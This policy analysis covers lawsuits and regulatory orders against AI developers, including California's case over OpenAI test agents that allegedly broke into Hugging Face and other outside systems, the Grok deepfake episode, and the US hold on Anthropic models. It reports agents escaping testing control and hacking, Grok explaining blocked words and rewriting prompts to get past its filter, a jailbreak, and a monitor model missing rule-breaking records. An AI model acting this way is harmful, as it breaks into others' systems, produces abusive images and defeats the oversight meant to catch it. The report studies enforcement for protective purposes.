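The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation. OpenAI allegedly answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

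Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Giving investigators the number suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide everything, but without the details nobody outside the company can tell which incidents were serious.

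California also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. The company allegedly kept testing its models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them, after assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. If internal documents confirm this, it could be the most damaging allegation, because OpenAI could hardly say it disagreed with rules it wrote itself. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had made a similar complaint.

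OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office multiple times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). California cites a counterexample from June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

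He also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and California has sued neither. But in September Bonta said that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. At present, nobody can fairly compare OpenAI's 80 incidents with Anthropic's six runs. California could answer the objection better by asking every large developer how often it has lost control of an agent, using the same definition for all of them.

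OpenAI says it has already made many of the changes a regulator would ask for. The state's main complaint about OpenAI's conduct since July is that the company won't explain what went wrong, which differs somewhat from resisting a fix. But a regulator can't specify a fix, or check that one worked, until it has that explanation, so a company that withholds it for long enough gets the same benefit as one that openly refuses to make the fix.

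### What California has to prove

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. "Unfair" is vaguer, and courts often decide it by weighing the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

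The claim that OpenAI misled the public is probably the easiest to prove. A judge can compare what the company said about its testing with its logs, without deciding how secure a test environment should be. OpenAI's best defense may be that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are too vague to be false.

It may be harder to prove that OpenAI broke an anti-hacking law. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is trying to prove this in a lawsuit it filed the day before Bonta's subpoena. The suit relies on a California statute that forbids intentionally accessing other people's computers without permission, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit, and it can argue that nobody at the company intended the agents to break in. The court would then have to decide whose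 intent counts when an agent acts on its own.

The nonprofit's second difficulty is that a private party can normally use the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property, and the group doesn't believe it was hacked. An attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss, which matters because the main victim isn't suing. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

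California's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. The state has to show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state says unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and ordinary people online more than it benefits society.

Most of the harm is still hypothetical, which weakens this claim. Bonta has warned of attacks on power grids and hospitals, but at Hugging Face the agents reached five customer datasets. Courts can stop a danger before it hurts anyone, but a judge will want evidence that serious harm is likely.

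Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. California cities and counties won a nuisance case against three companies over lead paint, partly because the companies had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to regulate products. OpenAI will probably make the same argument about AI.

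### What a loss would cost OpenAI

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of them, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice this. Its median researcher could easily cost the company more in a year.

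However, the court decides how to count violations, and the total could be far higher if it counted misleading statements. When California sued Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about surgical mesh, the courts counted the misleading communications. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about 242,000 violations at $1,250 each, or $302 million. If a court found that each defendant had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million. California would first have to show that customers received the statements, which is harder with a technical report on a website than with a leaflet in a doctor's office.

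California also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. This could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but the profits are hard to identify because the research model behind most of the break-in was never for sale. The state would have to connect OpenAI's profits to its conduct another way, such as by showing that businesses bought its products because of false claims about safety.

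A court order would be the most valuable remedy for safety. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. If OpenAI ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court, and the state would no longer have to prove that the original testing was illegal. The order could also bind the Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release.

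### The state laws for frontier AI

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later overhauled it. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) compares the three.

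| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit |
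| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

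Lawyers disagree on some of the Illinois dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start of whistleblower protection, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028. Until this is settled, a worried employee would be safer assuming the later date.

The Illinois audit is the most useful addition for a regulator. Every year, an independent auditor must list each way a developer departed from the law and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy. A developer that gets the same criticism two years in a row can't claim it had no notice, and the penalty for a second violation is three times as high. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature originally passed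 a similar audit duty, but the state removed it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by the industry.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said that the three states were starting to create a de facto national framework, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Similar state laws are cheaper to follow than fifty different ones. The laws also leave developers a lot of freedom, since each company writes its own framework.

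Critics of these laws object mainly to that freedom. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that nothing in the laws guarantees an adequate framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends them, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that disclosure is the right place to start. Both points seem right, though the lack of a minimum standard matters more to a regulator that wants a fix.

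### Why California used older laws

Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, although SB 53 had been in force for months when the agents broke out. The size of the penalty can't explain this choice, because one serious violation of SB 53 could cost OpenAI $1 million, more than twice the $400,000 for all 80 incidents under the older law.

A better explanation is that SB 53 covers less. Its penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It does not cover careless testing unless the framework rules it out. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers also amended the bill to limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and to exempt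 misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption.

The older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides for a fine, but Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. If the evidence shows that OpenAI broke its published framework, California could probably still add a claim under SB 53.

### Other states and the federal government

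OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight other states over ChatGPT's effects on users. The states say the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to the Florida Attorney General. Fortune (2026) reported that several states also sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety that month, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

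These cases are about a finished product and its users, so they need different evidence from a case about testing. But the two are starting to overlap. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it.

Other authorities are still collecting information about the break-in. Iowa leads a group of 15 states, including Texas and Alabama, that is seeking answers from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers together, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Myrow notes that such federal investigations can take years.

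With many authorities involved, OpenAI might agree on a fix with California and then learn that Florida wants a different one. The states could avoid conflicting demands by negotiating together, as they often do in large consumer cases. Companies tend to prefer one settlement to many, so a joint demand would also give the states more leverage.

### What a lawsuit can reveal

Even if California never gets a court order, the case could produce a fuller account of what happened. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, California can ask for internal messages and question employees under oath. Ho thinks this could be one of the lawsuit's main benefits.

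Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has already produced sworn testimony from Mira Murati about Sam Altman. Discovery in California's case might also establish how OpenAI learned of the break-in. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it. But in July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had found the activity.

A trial would also require California to prove its case in public. OpenAI would have a chance to show that its safeguards were reasonable by the standards of early 2026, and other developers would learn from the judgment what courts expect of them. The Commission's information requests offer nothing similar because outsiders don't see the full questions or the answers.

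Much of this depends on the case reaching trial, and many cases settle first. California also has a financial reason to settle. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A settlement could still be a good result if it included a public account of the facts, like the report on Gulf Oil's misconduct.

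### Slow courts and generalist judges

Lawsuits are often far too slow for AI. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in 2016, and the appeals court ruled six years later. Even if the OpenAI case took only three years, the company would have replaced its models several times by then, and probably its test environments too.

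California can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue within weeks. The judge would consider how likely the state is to win and which side would suffer more from a mistake. A regulator should compare expected harms in much the same way. A narrow request, such as keeping the most capable models off the internet during hacking tests, would have a much better chance than a request to stop all testing. OpenAI says it has already tightened internet access, so it would find a narrow order hard to oppose.

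The judge may also know little about AI. A San Francisco Superior Court judge might hear a contract dispute one month and a case about escaped agents the next. California judges can appoint a neutral expert, who would help the judge decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate. Supervising a technical order for years is harder, because the right safeguards will change and every change could require another hearing.

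The state could reduce this problem by asking for an order that specifies results instead of methods. For example, the order could require OpenAI to stop a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert, report every escape to the state within three days and pay an outside expert to check both. A judge could see that a run went on for two and a half hours without understanding how the model works.

### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

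California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR, and Bonta also cites OpenAI's research on how hard its models are to supervise. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. That would hurt everyone who depends on such reports, including regulators, because developers usually find defects first.

Suppose that a disclosed incident costs a company L in penalties, and that a hidden incident costs H if outsiders discover it, which happens with probability q. Disclosure is cheaper if

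L < q × H

If outsiders discover one in four hidden incidents, disclosing an incident is cheaper on average only if getting caught costs more than four times as much as disclosing. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't guarantee this. If a court counted the incident as one violation and the concealment as another, the penalty would be $2,500 for a disclosed incident and $5,000 for a hidden one that was discovered. Hiding incidents would then be cheaper unless outsiders discovered at least half of them. Bad publicity and legal fees add to these costs, but they can also make a company regret having disclosed an incident.

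The law punishes misleading statements, so a developer that promises strict oversight and falls short is easier to sue than one that promises nothing. This gives developers an incentive to promise less. SB 53 partly corrects that incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

California had good reason to sue. Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents as well as causing them, and if companies could avoid a lawsuit by disclosing a third of their incidents, they would have little reason to disclose the rest. The lawsuit may also encourage disclosure by showing companies that the state will eventually ask for the full number.

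A state could protect honest reporting without giving companies immunity, as US aviation regulators have done for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential system within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension, although accidents and crimes are excluded. California could similarly promise not to seek penalties for an incident that a developer reports within three days, explains fully and fixes on time. It could still seek a court order if the fix failed. A developer that left incidents out would lose the protection, so it would have much less reason to submit a partial list of 27.

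### Whether Washington could stop the states

The federal government could weaken this approach through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025, the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Later that year, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Bonta says California has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

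An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a win in court. The administration has not deterred the states so far. Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Many of the attorneys general who want more regulation are Republicans, including those of Alabama, Florida and Iowa, which makes it harder to dismiss state enforcement as a partisan campaign.

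Federal pre-emption threatens the frontier AI laws more than it threatens California's lawsuit. Congress could replace SB 53 with a federal standard and leave general laws against deception in place, as it has in many industries. That may be another advantage of suing under the older laws. But a broadly worded federal law could also stop a state judge from telling a developer how to test its models, leaving California with only a claim about misleading statements and a small penalty.

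There is a reasonable case for some federal control. A developer can't easily run one test environment for California and another for Texas, and a state judge's order could in practice set the rules for the whole country. ARI's proposal would keep most of the benefit of state enforcement by letting states set stricter rules than the federal standard. A developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any state rule that was no stricter.

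Replacing the state laws with a voluntary federal scheme would be much worse. The White House standards that OpenAI signed in September are not binding. The administration has delayed some model releases, but ARI says it used unspecified criteria. If Congress pre-empts the states before it gives a federal agency the power to demand documents and order fixes, a developer that resists fixes will have less to fear than it does now.

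## When to skip steps and stop a model

Lawsuits take years, and even a request for information takes weeks, but a defective model can do serious harm in days. A regulator should go straight to an order when serious, irreversible harm would probably happen before a warning could work. Concealment and repeated breaches are also reasons to skip steps, though they often call for a different kind of order.

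### Why a regulator might not wait

When harm is imminent, any deadline gives it time to occur. In early January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images that appeared to show children at an estimated rate of one every 41 seconds, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). At that rate, Grok would produce about 8,400 more during a four-day deadline.

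A regulator can justify an order with less certainty when the potential harm is severe. But if the harm is months away, the regulator still has time to talk with the developer.

Irreversible harm undermines tit for tat, because a fine next year can't take back a picture that thousands of people have already copied.

Friendly talks serve no purpose if the company is hiding information, and a warning gives it time to destroy evidence. The regulator should usually order the company to preserve documents and hand them over. It doesn't need to stop the model as well unless the evidence it already has suggests danger, or the company won't provide what is needed to rule danger out.

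A regulator should skip the lower steps when a company promised a fix and then let the same defect return. If the regulator starts again with a friendly letter, the company learns that each new breach brings no penalty at first. The earlier breach has to be similar to justify skipping steps. The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid checkmarks, advertising records and limits on researchers' access to data, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). That fine is some evidence of X's attitude to EU law, but very little evidence about whether the chatbot Grok was safe.

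### What Grok produced and how authorities responded

In December 2025 an update to Grok let people on X, which Musk also owned, alter photographs by typing a short request. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking it to undress real women and children, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A lower figure, 1.8 million, covers only images of women over nine days.

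Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission had meanwhile ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

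Indonesia and Malaysia went much further and blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. The Philippines followed a few days later. The blocks covered only Grok, as The Hans India's *California orders xAI to halt Grok’s non-consensual sexual deepfakes* makes clear, although some news reports describe bans on X itself.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The letter gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Bonta would have needed a court to force xAI to act, although several headlines called the letter an order. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the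 platform.

The company's first change, on 8 January, limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, which did little for safety. Virginia's attorney general alleges that it raised X's in-app purchase revenue by 18% in a day, while the separate Grok app and website stayed free and could make even more graphic pictures.

The second change was more serious. Late on 14 January, xAI said it had limited image editing for all users (Reuters, *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*). It also blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". But two days later, Reuters' tests showed that Grok was still making sexualised pictures privately on request (Free Malaysia Today, *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content*, 2026). In early February it did so even when testers warned that the people in the photographs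 had not consented (NDTV, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, 2026).

### Which step led to which fix

| Fix | Official steps that came before it | Official steps that came too late to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January: X limits image editing to subscribers | Ofcom's questions | The national blocks, Ofcom's investigation, California's letter, the Commission's investigation |
| 14 January: xAI limits image editing for all users | Ofcom's questions and investigation; the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; California's announcement the same day | California's letter, the Commission's investigation |
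| By October: the Grok service blocks pornographic images for UK users | All of the above, and months of talks with Ofcom | The state lawsuits in November |

The dates rule out some causes of the January fixes. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026) confirms that Ofcom had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, so no formal finding from Ofcom can have prompted the fixes either. But the dates can't show which of the remaining steps did, because several governments acted within nine days, while British ministers were threatening consequences and the public was furious. The blocks may have helped bring about the second fix, though nobody can show this.

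The best evidence that pressure worked comes from Britain. In its October update, Ofcom reported that after further talks, the company had stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic content with Grok's image tool. Other countries' demands don't easily explain a restriction that applies only in the UK. Ofcom has an interest in taking the credit, but the talks were backed by a threat, since in February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI under British rules that require age checks for pornography.

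Even so, the original defect remained. Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November and found that it still sexualised ordinary photographs without asking about consent. When it refused a request, it explained which words had been blocked and wrote a new prompt that got past the filter.

In the first week of January, Grok met the conditions for an immediate order. The images were spreading by the hour, and sexual images of children are indisputably illegal. An order to switch off the editing of real people's photographs would have been enough. Indonesia and Malaysia instead blocked the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company gave assurances.

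Ofcom acted informally partly by choice and partly because the law gave it no quick way to issue the narrower order. It has to publish a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can require changes, and only a court can block a site. Ofcom (2026) also said it couldn't investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover pictures a chatbot makes for one person.

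### Where the Grok cases stand

Ofcom's investigation is still open. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate gap in its age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision. Britain's data protection regulator has been investigating separately since February.

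*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission's case was also unfinished on 3 December. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Act, and none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that the EU's new ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect that week, will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce existing rules.

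California has not sued xAI. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so. Virginia says the company, by then part of SpaceX, met state officials but declined to sign an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a written promise to obey the law. The company replied that people who made sexual deepfakes had broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it screens every prompt and image (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). If the investigators' tests were accurate, the screening doesn't work very well.

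### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy moved from questions to an order in two days with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose free chatbot had suddenly become popular. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

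Nobody had shown that the chatbot was about to hurt anyone, so the case for acting quickly rested on the company's reply. A regulator can't negotiate a fix with a company that denies having to answer, and waiting out the 20 days would probably have achieved nothing. But here too it is hard to show what the order caused, because the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, the day before the order.

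The order also didn't restrict DeepSeek's R1 model itself. DeepSeek had published the model's weights on 20 January, so anyone could run a copy. These copies didn't matter much for privacy, because a person who runs the model on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data. But if the Garante had been worried about what the model could do, the order would have been nearly useless.

Orders like this work better on a company that wants access to the market. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after a similar order in 2023 and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. DeepSeek seems to have become more cooperative since. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about made-up answers.

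### The US hold on Anthropic's models

The US government has stopped a frontier model too, although its official testing scheme is voluntary. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had been out for three days. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

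The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the department had never used this power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use its models. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

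The immediate cause was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. People close to the matter said agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved it days before the release.

The two sides disagree about whether the government tried persuasion first. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another official as saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic said the company never received detailed concerns before the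 order. Both accounts could be true, since officials can ask for a pause without explaining what would satisfy them.

An emergency order needed a stronger case than this. Help with hacking can cause severe harm quickly, but the order didn't cover OpenAI's comparable models, so a determined attacker could have switched to those. The government was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Because the government stated no criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was about safety or the dispute.

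The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), but that pledge is too vague for anyone else to check.

### Criteria that nobody has published

In June the administration requested, but did not order, that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI agreed but objected to making this arrangement the long-term default. Refusing would have been risky after what had just happened to Anthropic.

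The administration has given conflicting accounts of its role. In July a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

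The White House says it finalised its framework for reviewing models on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House has not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies involved or the legal authority for it. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four federal offices in September to get this information. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework to be published.

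Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. But developers need to know the standard to fix their models to meet it, and the White House could safely publish what level of danger justifies a hold. It could also publish who decides, how long a hold can last and how a company can appeal.

The reviews also affect other countries' safety testing. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This probably explains why Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute in September, which would otherwise look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

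### What stopping a model can and can't do

A developer can, within hours, switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did. Stopping the model only gives the developer time to repair it. Security experts told The Irish Times that fixing a jailbreak like Fable's would take weeks and that new ones could still appear. A regulator that waits for a perfect fix may therefore never lift its order.

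National blocks are easier to get around, because a person can usually use a virtual private network to make their computer appear to be in another country. A block still stops most casual users, so it would have been fairly useful against Grok, where much of the harm came from how easy the tool was to use. It would do little against a foreign intelligence service.

If a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can order the developer to take down its own copy and stop offering the model as a service. The regulator can also ask hosting sites to remove their copies. People who have already downloaded the weights will keep them, so an order can fully stop a model only if the regulator issues it before the weights are published.

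Neither a sales ban nor the AI Act's recall power reaches models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The export order on Anthropic reached some internal use because it covered foreign employees, but American staff could have continued using models internally. For now, stopping internal work mostly depends on the developer choosing to, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

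Emergency orders also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable without notice, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warns that businesses abroad may lose American models they depend on. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Blocking a social network would do even more harm, because it would silence millions of people who never used the defective feature. Ofcom gives this as a reason to block sites only rarely.

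Anthropic let the government test Fable and received approval, but lost the model anyway. This gives other developers less reason to submit their models early.

### What a fair emergency order needs

The regulator should give written reasons that the company can act on. Lutnick's letter named a danger, but it would have been far more useful if it had included the prompts that got around the safeguard and the test Fable had to pass. The reasons should also explain why a narrower order wouldn't work.

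An emergency order should expire unless it is renewed. ARI proposes that federal emergency orders take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. An order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court took too long. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Only senior officials in named offices could issue these orders, which could cover training and internal use as well as public releases.

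Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court over Fable by the evening of Monday 15 June and explain why the same danger didn't justify stopping OpenAI's models. Anthropic could have brought its own test results. The government might still have won, because three days is little time to prepare a technical case and a judge may be reluctant to overrule officials on national security. But a regulator that has enough evidence to shut down a product in 90 minutes should be able to show it to a judge three days later.

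## How to check the fix and close the case

A regulator should close a case with an agreement firmer than the pledge that ended the US hold on Claude Fable 5. The agreement should say what the developer must fix, how to test the fix, who checks it and for how long, and what happens if the defect comes back. In the EU this could be a binding commitment, and in California a settlement that a judge can enforce.

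### A test the developer could fail

In the coding agent example, the fix could be that the agent uses only passwords its user has given it. "Better password security" would be too vague to check. Suppose the agent used somebody else's password in one in 500 tasks, and the regulator wants the rate below one in 10,000. If an outside laboratory runs n tasks without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

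Allowing no failures is harsh on a developer that has done good work. An agent with a true rate of one in 50,000, five times better than the target, would fail that test about 45% of the time. If the laboratory runs 47,500 tasks and allows one failure, it has the same 95% confidence, and that agent fails only about 25% of the time.

These figures assume that the laboratory notices every failure. It probably can in this case, because system logs show which passwords the agent used. Other defects are harder to spot, so testers often have a second AI model read the records. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't explained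 why. If its checker missed 51% of failures, the laboratory would need to run about 97,000 tasks instead of 47,500.

The developer shouldn't choose the checker's tools. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Related models may also miss the same problems.

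### When to ease off

Forgiveness gives a developer a reason to comply, but a regulator that closes the case too early loses its leverage while the developer still has a reason to backslide. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer racing its competitors could easily be tempted to cut monitoring to save that cost once nobody is checking. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a regulator that stops after one successful test knows little about the next model.

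The regulator can ease enforcement in stages. Once the fix passes its test, the regulator can lift the restriction that burdens the developer most, and keep the lighter checks until at least one new model has passed too.

The Federal Reserve did something similar with Wells Fargo, a US bank whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. On 2 February 2018 it ordered the bank not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. An independent review was originally due by September 2018. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, but kept the order's other terms in force at that point.

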